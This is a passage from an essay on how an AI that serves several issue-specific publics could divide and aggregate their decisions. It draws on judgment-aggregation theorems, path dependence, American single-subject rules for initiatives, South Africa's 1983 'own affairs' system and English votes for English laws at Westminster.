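| Economy public | Accepts or rejects | Same answer as on F | Accepts |
| Result if the AI respects both rights and unanimity | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

All three publics might accept "if F then C" for different reasons. The culture public may think a festival for fifty people makes a mockery of the real one. The health public may fear that if crowds come anyway and the authorities openly ignore the limit, people will learn to ignore the next one too. Traders don't want to rent stalls if their customers aren't allowed in.

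The AI must accept F, because the culture public agrees on it, and reject C, because the health public agrees on rejecting it. It must also accept F → C, because everybody does. But F and F → C imply C, which the AI must reject. If it follows the two decision rights and ignores F → C, it holds the festival with the limit in force, a combination that all three publics reject.

The contradiction appears only if F → C is on the agenda. If the AI asked only about F and C, it would find no logical link between them and the theorem would not apply, but it would still hold a festival that nobody wanted in that form. Leaving out the linking question makes the result look consistent without making it better for the people concerned. A designer who tests a partition for contradictions therefore has to ask the publics about combinations as well as single questions.

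### Ways to avoid the contradiction

Dietrich and List identify three conditions under which rights and unanimity can coexist. They prove these results for individuals' rights and say that the results extend to groups.

A contradiction can't arise if at least one person defers to the others by adopting each right-holder's judgment on their own question. The rule can then use that person's full set of judgments as the group's. The set is consistent because the person is, it matches each right-holder's judgment on their own question, and it includes everything that everyone accepts. A deferential trader would accept F because the culture public does and reject C because the health public does. The trader would then have to reject F → C to stay consistent, so F → C would no longer be unanimous and the group would not have to accept it.

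One trader among millions who rejected or doubted F → C would be enough to avoid the paradox. The paradox in its exact form would therefore be rare, and a strict unanimity rule would seldom constrain an AI serving a large region, because hardly any proposition has everyone's support. But designers would probably want the AI to respect near-unanimity too, since extrapolated volition is supposed to guide an AI where people's considered wishes agree. If the AI had to accept anything that 99 percent of people accept, the lone trader would make no difference, and avoiding the paradox would require more than 1 percent of the population to reject or doubt F → C.

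The contradiction also can't arise if at least one person is agnostic about the others' questions, meaning that the person's views are compatible with whatever the right-holders decide. An agnostic trader must have no opinion on F or C and must also not accept F → C, which would rule out F together with ¬C. The rule starts with the agnostic's views and adds each right-holder's answer to their own question. It can leave gaps where a right-holder has no answer, which is awkward for an AI with a festival due on Friday because doing nothing also has consequences.

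Theorem 5 gives the remaining possibility, which places no restriction on people's views. It requires that no question one rights holder decides be conditionally dependent on a question another decides. Dietrich and List picture people living on separate islands, whose affairs are unconnected. They call such cases rare, since almost all realistic collective decisions involve some interaction. The theorem makes precise the hope that government divides into nearly independent tasks, but it concerns logical links between the propositions on the agenda. It does not address the related question of whether people's preferences on one issue depend on how another turns out.

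Real publics would also overlap, whereas Theorem 2 concerns groups with no member in common. In *Consistent rights on property spaces*, Kretz (2021) found a general condition for rights to be compatible. When a set of results can't all hold together but would be consistent if any one of them were dropped, rights over those results are compatible only if the groups holding them share a member. In the festival case, one person belonging to both the health and culture publics would be enough. If both publics were unanimous, that person would accept F and reject C, and so would have to reject F → C.

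This protection is easily lost if a public can decide by majority, as any large one would have to. Suppose the culture and health publics each have 100 members, and 98 people belong to both. Of those 98, 49 accept F and C and 49 reject both. The two people who belong only to the culture public accept both, and the two who belong only to the health public reject both. The culture public then accepts F by 51 to 49, the health public rejects C by 51 to 49, and everyone accepts F → C. The contradiction is impossible only if the two publics share at least 99 of their 100 members.

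### Whether better-informed people would defer

An issue-specific base would use people's extrapolated volitions, which might be more deferential to other publics than their present wishes are. A member of the culture public who understood how infections spread might leave the limit on gatherings to the health public, and someone who had thought about why each public has its own questions might stop wanting to decide the other publics' questions. This is conjecture, since nobody has yet worked out anyone's extrapolated volition.

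The closest evidence comes from studies of discussion. In *Collective Wisdom*, List reports some empirical support for the idea that intense deliberation makes people's judgments more cohesive, but he stresses that deliberation doesn't guarantee this. Judgments are cohesive in this sense if people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. Majority voting by a single group then gives consistent results, as long as each person's own judgments are consistent.

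The festival case already has that pattern. The people who accept F and C can be placed on the left and those who reject both on the right, and everyone accepts F → C. A majority vote of the whole region would produce either a festival without limits or no festival, a consistent result either way, but separate decision rights still produce the contradiction. More cohesion of this kind would help an AI that relied on the same group of people for every question, but not one that relied on a different group for each issue.

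Reflection might even make the conflict more common. People who have thought little about the festival may not notice that F and C are linked, while people who know more will probably see the link and agree about it. They could still disagree about how much illness a festival is worth. Extrapolation would then strengthen agreement on F → C without changing the publics' answers to F and C.

A system of rights that works only because people happen to be deferential is also insecure. On the republican account of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, a free person is secure against arbitrary interference. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this account runs into Sen's paradox, and that its defenders cannot easily avoid the paradox by restricting the views people hold. A minority whose right to its festival depended on other people's restraint would likewise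 have reason to ask what would happen if that restraint failed.

### Deciding one question after another

Governments usually take questions one at a time. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, working paper 2002, journal article 2004) examines what happens when earlier decisions bind later ones. In the model, if the propositions a group has already accepted logically settle the next one, the group accepts what follows, even if its members dislike it. Otherwise, the group follows its initial view.

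In one of his examples, a government of three ministers is considering more money for education, health care and defence. Each minister supports a different two of the three increases, so each increase has a majority of two to one. The ministers all oppose a tax rise but agree that paying for all three increases would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, approve more money for education and health care, and then have to refuse it for defence. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all three increases and have to accept a tax rise that every minister opposes.

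List proves that deciding the questions in different orders can lead to opposite answers on a proposition if and only if the group's initial views are inconsistent in a way that bears on that proposition. The result applies however the group forms those views, including when separate publics supply them. In the festival case, the initial views are F, ¬C and F → C, and any two of them rule out the third.

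| Order of decisions | Result | Whose view loses |
|---|---|---|
| F → C, then F, then C | Festival without limits | Health public |
| F → C, then C, then F | No festival | Culture public |
| F, then C, then F → C | Festival under the limit | Everyone |

If the AI treats the shared view as fixed from the start, taking F first gives a festival without limits and taking C first gives no festival, even though everyone's opinions are the same in both cases. The public whose question comes second can't use its right to decide that question.

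Something similar may have happened in the French Constituent Assembly in 1789, in a case that List takes from the social theorist Jon Elster. In simplified terms, the Assembly had three groups of roughly equal size and was deciding whether to have two chambers. The moderates wanted to stabilize the regime and thought a second chamber would do so. The reactionaries also thought it would, but didn't want stability. The radicals wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it. The Assembly voted directly on the second chamber and rejected it. If it had first voted on whether stability was desirable and whether a second chamber would bring it, a majority might have said yes to both, which would have supported having two chambers. Elster admits that this assumes nobody would have voted strategically.

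Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the outcome, and in an AI system the classifier or a scheduling program may set it. People can also gain by misrepresenting their views. In the government example, the minister who cares most about defence can vote against the health care increase, despite supporting it, to leave room for defence later. An AI that inferred people's extrapolated volitions instead of asking for votes might be harder to fool, but it would still have to choose an order, and its wording of the questions could also affect the outcome. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the same model to explain why people choose differently when the same problem is presented differently.

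There are sometimes good reasons to let earlier decisions bind later ones, and List mentions legal precedent, a government's credibility and the harm done by reversing course. If the culture public approved the festival in spring and pilgrims have already paid for their travel, cancelling it does more harm than refusing it would have. But the same reasoning protects an emergency limit that the health public imposed the week before anyone applied for a licence. List also mentions a rule that favours the newest decision, but this would give the advantage to whichever group decided last. The AI would also need a way to choose which earlier decision to revise.

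### Whether unanimity should give way

Many people would respond to the paradox by giving up unanimity. Dietrich and List note that Sen later defended doing so where individual rights are at stake. People can agree on something for reasons that deserve little respect, such as a wish to control how others live. Lewd and Prude agree that Prude, rather than Lewd, should read the book, but Lewd wants to annoy Prude and Prude wants to protect Lewd from himself. A liberal can reasonably ignore such an agreement.

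In practice, groups do not always treat unanimity as binding. Some vote on the premises of an argument and then accept whatever conclusion follows. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) shows that this procedure can also override a judgment that every member shares.

The case for overriding a unanimous judgment is strongest when groups have the right to decide a question because of their expertise. On the carbon dioxide committee, each half rejects b, the prediction of warming, because of its opinion on a question the other half knows more about. Suppose each half is right 90 percent of the time about its own proposition, and their errors are independent. Both are then right about 81 percent of the time, and b is true whenever both are right. The committee should therefore expect warming even though none of its members does. Dietrich and List leave open whether unanimous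 judgments should be overridden in general, because the answer depends on how competent people are on each proposition and whether their errors are independent.

The festival is a harder case, because the health public's right to decide C rests only partly on medical knowledge. The agreement on F → C also isn't obviously meddlesome. The culture public is entitled to an opinion on whether a festival for fifty people is worth having, and the health public to one on whether a limit that people openly ignore is worth keeping.

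The alternative is to weaken the rights. Dietrich and List suggest that a right might lapse when it conflicts with another right or with a unanimous view, and they cite a proposal by Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees that some rights should be easier to override than others. In the festival case, letting either the culture public's right or the health public's right lapse would restore consistency. The AI would therefore need a further rule to choose which right lapses, and that choice would decide whether the festival took place.

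The publics could also give up their rights voluntarily. If the festival is certain to go ahead, the health public would rather lift the limit than see people ignore it. The culture public might rather cancel the festival than hold it for fifty people if the limit is certain to stay. So each has a reason to wait for the other to give way, and if neither does, the festival opens under a limit that all three publics think it should not have.

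## American single-subject rules and the search for a neutral test

An AI could avoid holding a festival that nobody wants by treating the festival and the limit on gatherings as one question, but it would need a way to tell that they are one. Courts in much of the United States face a similar task. In 24 states, citizens can draft a law or a constitutional amendment, collect signatures and put it to a statewide vote, a procedure called the initiative. Marshfield (2026) reports in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* that 18 of these states allow an initiative to cover only one subject. Opponents can therefore ask judges to strike an initiative from the ballot for covering more than one, and the judges have to decide what counts as one subject.

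These rulings settle less than dividing a decision into issues would under an issue-specific base. The same electorate votes on every initiative, so a court decides only which provisions share a ballot question. An AI with a separate public for each issue would also decide who answers each question. But American judges have published such rulings with written reasons for generations, so their record is good evidence on whether anyone can separate issues neutrally.

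### Why "subject" has no fixed size

Courts give two reasons for the rule. The main one is to prevent logrolling, or combining proposals that would each fail alone into a package that passes. Suppose 30 percent of voters want a stadium, a different 30 percent want a tax break for farmers, and each group would accept the other's proposal to get its own. Each proposal would lose alone, but the package would pass with 60 percent. Judges also object to riding, or attaching an unpopular provision to a popular one. The second reason is that a measure with many parts may confuse voters.

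States originally wrote the rule to restrain legislatures. Marshfield read 63 state constitutional debates that discussed it and found that delegates worried mostly about laws that benefited particular people or places, such as divorces, company charters and grants to single towns. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the laws that Indiana passed in 1849 and 1850 were of this kind, and legislators traded votes to get them. In 1912 Ohio became the first state to extend the rule to initiatives, but its convention never discussed whether the rule suited initiatives. Marshfield concludes that this history gives courts no reason to forbid every package that appeals to different groups of voters.

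The wording of the rule doesn't help much either. California's constitution bars an initiative "embracing more than one subject" but doesn't define "subject." The legal scholar Daniel Lowenstein pointed out in 1983 that any collection of provisions falls under one subject if the description is general enough, and that even the simplest idea can be split into parts that someone could call separate subjects. Montana's supreme court remarked that an initiative to "improve Montana's government" could amend nearly the whole state constitution and still have a single subject.

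A Florida case from 1998 shows how a court can narrow a subject. A proposed initiative would have given patients a right to choose their health care providers that "shall not be denied or limited by law or contract". The Florida Supreme Court found two subjects in the last three words, a ban on limits that the government imposes and a ban on limits that private parties agree to. A voter might want only the first, perhaps because an insurance plan with a short list of doctors costs less, but would have to vote for both or neither. The court therefore held that the initiative was a logroll and struck it down.

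Marshfield objects that the initiative could just as logically be described as a single ban on limiting patients' choice. The court had also merely imagined voters who would support only part of it. Someone can always imagine such voters, so it is hard to see which initiative would survive. By the same reasoning, the court could have treated doctors and dentists as separate subjects.

It could also rule out ordinary compromises. In another of Marshfield's examples, 10 percent of voters want no restrictions on abortion, 41 percent want access only until a fetus could survive outside the womb, and 49 percent want to keep the existing law, which is much stricter. An initiative that protects access up to that point doesn't give the 10 percent everything they want, but 51 percent of voters prefer it to the existing law.

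### Separable preferences

In *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule*, law professors Cooter and Gilbert (2010) proposed that courts draw the boundary between subjects by looking at voters' preferences instead of the wording. Courts would ask whether those preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one provision doesn't depend on what happens to the other. Most people who want a new library want it whether or not schools close on Lincoln's birthday, so their preferences on the two are separable. Someone who would accept a new tax only if it paid for a hospital has non-separable preferences on the tax and the hospital.

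*Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a chapter of a mathematics textbook, defines the idea for any number of proposals. Let S be a set of proposals, let x and y be two ways of settling the proposals in S, and let z and w be two ways of settling all the others. A voter's preferences on S are separable if, for every choice of x, y, z and w:

- the voter prefers (x, z) to (y, z) exactly when the voter prefers (x, w) to (y, w).

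Under Cooter and Gilbert's test, provisions on which most voters have separable preferences are different subjects and must appear separately on the ballot. If most voters' preferences are not separable, the provisions are one subject and a sponsor may combine them. The Florida initiative might still have failed this test, because many voters may have had independent opinions on laws and contracts, but the court would have needed evidence about actual voters.

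Under this test, the festival and the limit on gatherings are clearly one subject. All three publics link the two questions, so their preferences are non-separable.

### Three votes that produce the worst result

*A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) showed that when voters' views on one question depend on the results of others, separate votes can produce the combination that every voter likes least. Suppose a region is voting on whether to build a clinic, a theatre and a market hall. Each of three voters wants two of the buildings, and all three think that paying for all of them would bankrupt the region.

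| | Clinic | Theatre | Market hall | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's first choice | Yes | Yes | No | All three buildings |
| Voter 2's first choice | Yes | No | Yes | All three buildings |
| Voter 3's first choice | No | Yes | Yes | All three buildings |
| Majority on each | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | |

If the voters follow their first choices, the region builds all three and everybody gets their last choice. The result would be the same with a thousand voters of each kind. This happens because the voters' preferences are non-separable. Voter 1 wants the clinic if the theatre is the only other building, but would rather give up the clinic than have all three. Voter 1 cannot express this on a ballot with three separate questions.

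A single electorate needs at least three proposals to go wrong in this way. If nobody's first choice includes both of two buildings, there can't be a majority for each, because any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) generalises this result. When every voter's answers respect a restriction, the majority's answers are certain to respect it too only if the restriction amounts to a set of conditions that each link at most two questions. The restriction "not all three buildings" links three. Separate publics may have no voter in common, so two questions can be enough to cause the problem, as they were in the festival case.

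Lacy and Niou found that voting on the questions one at a time rules out a result that is worst for everyone. Once the clinic and the theatre have passed, all three voters reject the market hall. But voter 1 gets their first choice only because the market hall was voted on last. Putting a package on the ballot has a similar drawback. If every voter would rather have any two buildings than none, any two-building package would pass unanimously, so the initiative's sponsor could choose which building to leave out. Cooter and Gilbert's test would let the sponsor combine the proposals but doesn't help in choosing which ones to combine.

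### Whether packages do more harm than good

The economist John Matsusaka and the election lawyer Richard Hasen had two main doubts about the test. The first was that it would forbid useful packages. Their example, in *Some Skepticism About the “Separable Preferences” Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (2010), has two projects, A and B, and three voters. The numbers are each voter's gain or loss from a project.

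| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | +100 | −1 | −1 | +98 |
| Project B | −1 | +100 | −1 | +98 |
| Both | +99 | +99 | −2 | +196 |

Every voter has separable preferences, so the test requires a separate vote on each project, and each loses by two to one. As a package, they pass by two to one, and the voters are much better off in total. Now suppose that each loss is 60 instead of 1. Each project then has a net value of −20. The package still passes by two to one, because voters 1 and 2 each gain 40 while voter 3 loses 120. The votes are the same in both versions, so no one can tell from the result whether the package was worth having.

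In their *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka* (2010), Cooter and Gilbert accept that a particular logroll may be beneficial, but argue that the average one in an initiative is probably harmful. Good trades require easy bargaining between people who represent everyone affected. Tens of thousands of voters can't negotiate with one another, and nobody elected the sponsors who write initiatives. This argument shows that sponsors are unlikely to find the best possible package, but not that their packages are usually worse than no change, which is the comparison that matters to a voter. Hasen and Matsusaka know of no evidence either way.

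Cooter and Gilbert have a better argument from majority rule. They say that a majority's will has no clear meaning when a vote covers several dimensions of policy, because majority preferences can form a cycle. In Hasen and Matsusaka's own example, a majority prefers projects A and B together to neither, a majority prefers neither to A alone, and a majority prefers A alone to both. Voting on A and B separately at least gives a result that doesn't depend on how a sponsor packages them.

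Even so, voters with separable preferences may dislike what separate votes produce. Suppose five people vote on three unrelated proposals. Two of them support all three, and each of the others supports a different one and opposes the rest. Every proposal passes by three to two. Yet three of the five voters lose on two of the three proposals, and if they care equally about each, they would rather have rejected everything. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) analyses this problem, which is named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Separability does prevent the outcome in the three-buildings example. The result that a voter with separable preferences ranks last is the opposite of their first choice on every proposal, so if everyone ranked the same result last, nobody would have voted for any part of it.

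### Measuring separability

Hasen and Matsusaka's second doubt was practical. Judges would have to rely mainly on opinion polls, and pollsters can change the answers by changing the wording. Campaigners who knew that a case would depend on a poll could also try to influence the answers, for example by advertising that same-sex marriage and civil unions are the "same issue". Many people know too little about subjects such as how electoral districts are drawn for a poll to be reliable. Judges with conflicting polls would fall back on their own intuitions.

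Cooter and Gilbert concede that judges who lack information about voters' preferences could let ideology influence their rulings. They reply that judges already do this under the existing tests, and that a more objective test would leave fewer doubtful cases. Sponsors could also draft their initiatives to comply, so fewer cases would reach court. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on sponsors being able to find out more easily than judges which proposals voters link.

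An AI that could work out people's considered wishes wouldn't depend on the wording of a poll, but it would still have to deal with disagreement, because people differ in which questions they link. In *A theory of nonseparable preferences in survey responses*, Lacy reports which party people wanted to control Congress. About 40 percent wanted the Republicans and 23 percent the Democrats, whoever was president. These 63 percent had separable preferences. The other 37 percent had non-separable preferences, with 18 percent wanting the president's opponents to control Congress and 19 percent wanting the president's own party to do so. A majority test would treat the presidency and Congress as separate subjects, so the 37 percent would have to answer one question without knowing the answer to the other.

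Such a voter can only guess. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) describes someone who wants ham on a pizza only if it also has pineapple. That person can vote against ham to be safe, or vote for it and hope that pineapple passes too.

The majority test can also block a combined measure that voters clearly want. Hasen and Matsusaka imagine an initiative on same-sex marriage and civil unions that has overwhelming support as a package. If 51 percent of people told a pollster that they don't think the two issues are linked, a judge would have to remove the initiative from the ballot, even though most voters wanted to vote on it as it stood.

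One view can also depend on another without the reverse being true. In another of Lacy's examples, many Americans during the Cold War wanted American journalists to have free access to communist countries in any case, but would admit communist journalists only in return. This suggests deciding the question of American journalists' access first, more than it suggests treating the two questions as separate issues.

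### How judges voted

On one day in March 2006, the Florida Supreme Court struck down an initiative on electoral districts for covering several subjects and upheld one on marriage. The districting initiative would have had a commission draw both state and federal districts and required each district to elect one member. The marriage initiative defined marriage as between a man and a woman and also barred civil unions, and the court held that both parts concerned marriage. A Georgia court struck down a very similar marriage measure for covering two subjects, but the state's supreme court reversed the ruling.

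In *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011), Hasen and Matsusaka summarise their study of whether judges' political views could explain such differences. They collected 765 votes by appeal court judges in 154 single-subject cases from 1997 to 2006, in five states that use initiatives heavily. They classified each judge as a Democrat or a Republican, using the appointing governor's party if they had no direct evidence. They classified initiatives as liberal, conservative or neither, and assumed that Democrats would agree with liberal initiatives and Republicans with conservative ones.

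| Enforcement | States | Votes to uphold when the judge probably agreed | Votes to uphold when the judge probably disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Colorado, Florida, Oregon | 83.2% | 41.1% |
| Lenient | California, Washington | 88.3% | 80.6% |

The gap was about 42 percentage points in the strict states and about 8 in the lenient ones. It persisted when Hasen and Matsusaka controlled for the length of the initiative, the level of the court and the time until the judge's next election. Politics still had some influence in the lenient states, where judges were about 1.7 times as likely to vote to strike an initiative down if they probably disagreed with it, compared with 3.5 times in the strict states. But judges in the lenient states struck down so few initiatives that this made much less difference.

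This is strong evidence that people with wide discretion to divide issues tend to divide them in ways that suit their own values when they can see which side the division helps. In *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011), Hasen and Matsusaka explain that their results don't imply deliberate partisanship, and suggest that politics influences judges' decisions when they have no neutral principle to apply. An AI's classifier could have the same problem.

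The study can't establish which rulings were wrong, because there is no agreed count of the subjects in each initiative. This matters because 70 percent of the judges were Democrats and 57 percent of the initiatives were conservative. If conservative initiatives in the strict states covered more subjects, part of the gap would have an innocent explanation that controlling for length might not remove. Five states are also too few to prove that strict enforcement widened the gap, since the states differ in other ways.

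The study also does not show that subjects are purely a matter of opinion. In a 2011 article, Gilbert tried to work out the legally correct result for a sample of cases and concluded that both law and ideology influenced the judges, though Matsusaka and Hasen criticise the method. Judges also sometimes rule against their apparent sympathies. *The Future of the Newly Revitalized Single-Subject Rule* (Adler, 2022) describes how Arizona's supreme court unanimously struck down a Republican-passed bill that dealt with mask mandates and voter fraud, among other things. Republican governors had appointed all seven justices. The case concerned a legislature's bill, not an initiative, but it suggests that some combinations are so miscellaneous that judges of any politics will reject them.

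Strict enforcement has continued in some states. In 2020 Nebraska's supreme court kept a medical cannabis initiative off the ballot because it had sections on cultivation, possession, health insurance and other matters. According to CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024), Nebraska judges have said initiatives should meet a stricter standard than the legislature's bills. Marshfield (2026) reports that courts have not adopted Cooter and Gilbert's test, and still relies on Hasen and Matsusaka's study as the main evidence of how judges behave.

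Marshfield prefers a lenient rule, under which courts would allow any initiative on general policy that has a sensible common theme and let voters judge the package. A court that still objected could order separate ballot questions instead of striking down the whole initiative. This would make a mistaken ruling less harmful, but only when voters' preferences are separable. They weren't in the example of the three buildings, where separate questions produced the result that everyone ranked last.

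### Whose links would count

A lenient single-subject rule works for initiatives because the same people vote however a court describes the subject. It would not work for an AI that has to send each package to one of several issue-specific publics. If the AI accepted any sensible common theme, it could put the festival under "public safety" or "religious life", and each description would give the whole decision to a different group. So the AI would need the kind of principled test that Cooter and Gilbert were looking for.

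For a single person, separability comes close to being a neutral test. What a person wants on one question either depends on the outcome of another or it doesn't, and nobody has to decide whether "health" is a broad or a narrow word. But *Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives a more complicated example, in which someone choosing a dessert always prefers to have chocolate syrup and always prefers to have milk. With ice cream, the person would rather add only syrup than only milk, but without ice cream the order is reversed. Syrup and milk are each separable from everything else individually, but not as a pair. An AI could treat them as separate questions if it needed only the person's first choice, but not if it was looking for a second-best compromise.

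The test also works for a group whose members all link the same questions, as they do with the festival and the limit on gatherings. Even then, it shows only that one body should decide both questions, not whether that body should be the health public or the culture public.

Publics that link questions differently can't use the test without first choosing whose links count. Worshippers may think a festival isn't worth holding without its shared meal, which makes the meal and the festival one subject. The health public may want to cancel the meal whatever happens to the rest of the festival, which makes the meal a separate subject. If the AI follows the worshippers' preferences, the culture public probably decides about the meal along with the festival. If it follows the health public's, the health public probably decides about the meal. A majority of the whole region could decide which links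 count, but the people who see the meal as part of the rite might be a small minority there.

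## Officials who certify whose issue it is, in South Africa and at Westminster

If no test can settle whose view of a question counts, a constitution can appoint someone to classify the question. South Africa did this from 1984 to 1994, and the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the United Kingdom's parliament at Westminster, did it from 2015 to 2021. In both places, one official's certificate determined which representatives could pass a law or block part of one. In South Africa this official was the State President, who also led the government. In the Commons it was the Speaker, who chairs debates and gives up party politics to do so.

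These two officials decided who had a vote, which American judges applying a single-subject rule do not do. A classifier would make the same kind of decision under an issue-specific base, but the comparison isn't exact, because the officials sorted representatives by race in South Africa and by territory at Westminster.

### Three chambers and a list of "own affairs"

Under apartheid, South African law assigned people to racial groups, and until 1984 only White people could elect the national parliament. In November 1983 White voters approved a constitution that also gave a vote to Indian people and to people classified as "Coloured", the official term for several groups, mostly of mixed descent. The South African Government's *Republic of South Africa Constitution Act 110 of 1983* (1983) created separate chambers for White, Coloured and Indian people.

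| Chamber | Group | Members | Electors who chose the State President | Seats it filled on the President's Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Assembly | White | 178 | 50 | 20 |
| House of Representatives | Coloured | 85 | 25 | 10 |
| House of Delegates | Indian | 45 | 13 | 5 |

Black South Africans, the majority of the population, had no chamber and no vote. The government treated them as citizens of separate "homelands" that had little real power. The Act left them out of its definition of a population group and gave the State President the "control and administration of Black affairs".

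For the other three groups, the Act divided government into own affairs and general affairs. An own affair was a matter that "specially or differentially" affected one group's identity or its way of life, culture, traditions and customs. Only that group's chamber legislated on it. Everything else was a general affair, which went to all three chambers. A schedule listed 14 kinds of own affair, most with conditions.

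| Own affair | What lay outside the chamber's control |
|---|---|
| Education at all levels | Funding norms, teachers' pay and registration, standards for syllabuses and examinations |
| Hospitals, clinics and school medical services | Anything that a general law regulated |
| Social welfare | Funding norms, registration of social workers, control of charitable collections |
| Housing and community development | Which areas each group could use, and norms for housing finance |
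| Art, culture and recreation | Competitive sport, and anything that did not mainly affect the group |
| Finance for own affairs | Taxes and loans |

The schedule also covered local government, agriculture, water supply and the appointment of marriage officers. Culture was subject to fewer conditions than education or health, where a chamber would have needed far more money to make changes.

The State President decided any dispute about whether a matter was an own affair. The South African Government's Act required him to decide so that one group's institutions did not affect the interests of any other group, including groups the Act didn't define. Judges could not ask whether his classification was right, even though this rule appeared to give strong protection, including to Black people. They could check only whether he had consulted the Speaker and the chairmen of the chambers before issuing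 a certificate, and he could consult them however he liked. A bill he did not certify counted as a general affair, and he didn't have to consult anyone before leaving it uncertified.

His power also covered amendments. If a chamber amended an own-affairs bill and he certified that the amendment went beyond own affairs, the bill could not become law until the chamber dropped or replaced the amendment.

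### Who controlled the schools

Education shows how the division worked. Suppose the House of Representatives wanted Coloured schools to receive as much money per pupil as White schools, and a Coloured family wanted a place at the nearby White school.

Running Coloured schools was an own affair, so the chamber could decide how to divide its education budget. But it couldn't levy taxes or borrow. Its money came from a formula in a general law and any extra sums that general laws granted. General laws could also set teachers' pay and the norms for running and building costs. Equal funding therefore needed legislation from all three chambers.

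When the chambers disagreed, the State President could send the bill to the President's Council, whose decision counted as Parliament's. The majority in the House of Assembly, the White chamber, could choose 20 of the council's 60 members. The State President appointed another 25, but 10 of those had to be nominees of opposition parties in the three chambers, which left him a free choice of 15. He and the House of Assembly majority could therefore choose 35 members between them, so a bill that only the White chamber had passed could become law. The State President also decided whether a bill that only the Coloured chamber had passed reached the council.

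The same White majority could also elect the State President, who needed more than half the votes in an electoral college of 88. The House of Assembly chose 50 of its members by resolution. The other chambers could gain little by refusing to cooperate. The State President could set a deadline, as short as 14 days, after which a chamber that had not decided on a bill counted as having rejected it. If a chamber could not function because its members stayed away, Parliament carried on without it.

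The family who wanted a place at the White school had even less influence. White education was an own affair of White people, so the chamber that represented the family had no vote on it. Even a sympathetic White minister needed the State President's approval to admit the child, because the schedule required it before one group's departments could serve people from another.

So the Coloured chamber could be outvoted on funding and could not vote at all on admissions. Its one real veto was over changes to the schedule, which required a majority in every chamber, and the council could not override a refusal. But the White chamber had the same veto and more reason to keep the schedule as it was.

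### The Speaker's certificate

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland gained their own legislatures in the late 1990s, but England did not. Scottish members of the Commons could still vote on English hospitals, while English members had no say over Scottish ones. People call this the West Lothian question, after the constituency of Tam Dalyell, who raised it in 1977. Gover and Kenny (2018), in *Answering the West Lothian Question?*, give the example of a vote in November 2003, when the Commons rejected by 17 votes an amendment meant to stop the government from setting up a new kind of hospital in England, although members for English constituencies supported it by the same margin.

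In October 2015 a Conservative government introduced "English votes for English laws", or EVEL. Only Conservatives voted for it. Under the standing order that UK Parliament publishes, the Speaker had to examine most government bills and certify any clause or schedule that met two conditions:

- It related exclusively to England, or to England and Wales.
- A legislature elsewhere in the United Kingdom had the power to make a corresponding law for its own area.

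When judging whether a clause related exclusively to one area, the Speaker had to disregard "any minor or consequential effects outside the area in question". He could consult two senior members and had to announce his decision, but the order did not require him to give reasons.

The Commons already had a similar rule for Scottish bills, which Oliver Heald (2011), a Conservative MP, quoted in a debate. Under it, the Speaker could not refuse a certificate merely because a bill made minor consequential amendments to laws that covered England and Wales. That rule concerned changes to the wording of other laws, while the 2015 rule referred to effects, a much wider term.

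A certified clause went to a committee of all the members for English constituencies, or for English and Welsh ones. Other members could speak there but not vote. If the committee refused its consent and no compromise followed, the clause dropped out of the bill. The whole House still had to approve the bill, so English members could block a law but not pass one alone, an arrangement some people called a double veto. Every member kept a vote on the government's spending estimates.

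### Sunday shopping and Scottish pay

In March 2016 the government asked the Commons to let councils in England and Wales extend the hours of large shops on Sundays. Scotland did not limit those hours. According to the Church Times (2016), the proposal lost by 317 votes to 286, with 27 Conservatives voting against their own government.

The measure was about shopping hours, but it clearly affected several domains. In the official record, Hansard (2016), Stephen Timms read out a shop worker's fear that pressure to work longer on Sundays would make it impossible to go to church. David Burrowes, who led the Conservative rebels, worried about separated parents who saw their children only at weekends, and cited a forecast that the wider grocery trade would lose 3,270 jobs. Alex Chalk thought that the people of Cheltenham should be able to choose their own shopping hours. Assigning the measure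 to a single public for religion, family life or the economy would have been harder than what the Speaker had to do.

Scottish members and their allies also argued that the measure would lower pay in Scotland. Parallel Parliament's *Enterprise Bill Debate* (2016) records the reasoning of Bill Esterson, a Labour member. Many shop workers earned time and a half on Sundays, which the big nationwide retailers could afford because most of their large shops opened for only six hours. If shops in England and Wales opened for longer, the retailers would cut the premium to save money, probably everywhere. Esterson estimated that a Scottish worker on an average shift would lose £1,400 a year. Hannah Bardell of the Scottish National Party complained that the government's 44-page impact assessment had only one paragraph on premium pay.

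Conservatives had good replies. Chris Philp pointed out that Bardell was voting against arrangements that Scotland already had. John Stevenson asked whether it was fair for a Scottish business to have an advantage over one nine miles away. The side effects went both ways, because Scotland's opening hours affected English shops near the border, yet no English member had a vote on them.

Gover and Kenny (2016) calculate in *Sunday Trading and the Limits of EVEL* that the government would have won the Sunday trading vote by 21 if Scotland's 59 MPs had not taken part.

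The Speaker probably left the clause uncertified because it also changed workers' rights to refuse Sunday work, a change that applied in Scotland, and not because of its effect on Scottish pay. He had to classify whole clauses, so one provision that applied in Scotland kept the clause out of the procedure. Gover and Kenny think he would probably have certified the trading provisions if the government had put them in a separate clause. He would then have treated the effect on Scottish pay as irrelevant, although it was the main reason the Scottish National Party gave for voting at all.

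The timing also left little room for the argument about pay. Parallel Parliament (2016) records Speaker John Bercow telling members that his provisional certificate was available before that day's debate began. A final certificate was due after the vote on the clause. A classifier can work this quickly from the text of a proposal, but judging its effects requires hearing from the people who expect to be affected.

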